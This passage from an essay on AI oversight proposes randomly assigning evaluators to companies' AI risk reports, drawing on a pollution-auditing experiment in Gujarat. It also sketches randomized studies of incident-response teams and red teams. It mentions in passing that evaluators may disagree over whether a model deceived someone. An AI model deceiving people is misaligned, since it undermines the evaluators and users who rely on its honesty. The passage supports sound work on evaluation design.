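A similar scheme for AI would begin with a list of approved evaluators and a central fund that AI companies pay into. If the list had five names and an outside body drew one at random for each risk report, a company would have a one-in-five chance of getting the evaluator it preferred, and an evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing the company. A second evaluator would repeat a fifth of the tests. This would be a large change for Accenture, which Anthropic chose and pays. METR already takes no payment, so the main difference for METR would be that a company could not respond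 to a harsh report by declining to invite it again.

The repeat checks would be harder to copy than the payments. Two laboratories measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether an AI model deceived someone. Checks would work best for narrow results, such as how many of 100 tasks a model completed. Every evaluator on the list would also need clearance from every company. Judging by METR's separate teams and confidentiality rules, that would be expensive.

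Penalties also matter. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the study, so the plants had a good reason to clean up once honest reports reached the regulator. An honest report about an AI model would have less effect if nobody who read it could act on it.

### Testing the same questions on AI teams

The people in these experiments flew simulated drones, treated children or measured factory waste; none investigated an AI model. An experiment on AI responders could replay an old incident with a planted cause and ask randomly assembled teams to find it. Suppose half of the ordinary teams find the cause, and adding an alignment specialist raises the share to three-quarters. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need nearly 60 teams of each kind. In teams of three, that is about 350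 people, far more than any single evaluator has.

Red teams would be easier to study, because they do similar work many times and can count what they find. If Microsoft's red team had randomly chosen which of its first 80 operations would include an outside specialist, it could have compared about 40 operations with one to about 40 without. The organisers could plant the same number of known flaws in each product, so that a team with an easier product would not look better than it was.
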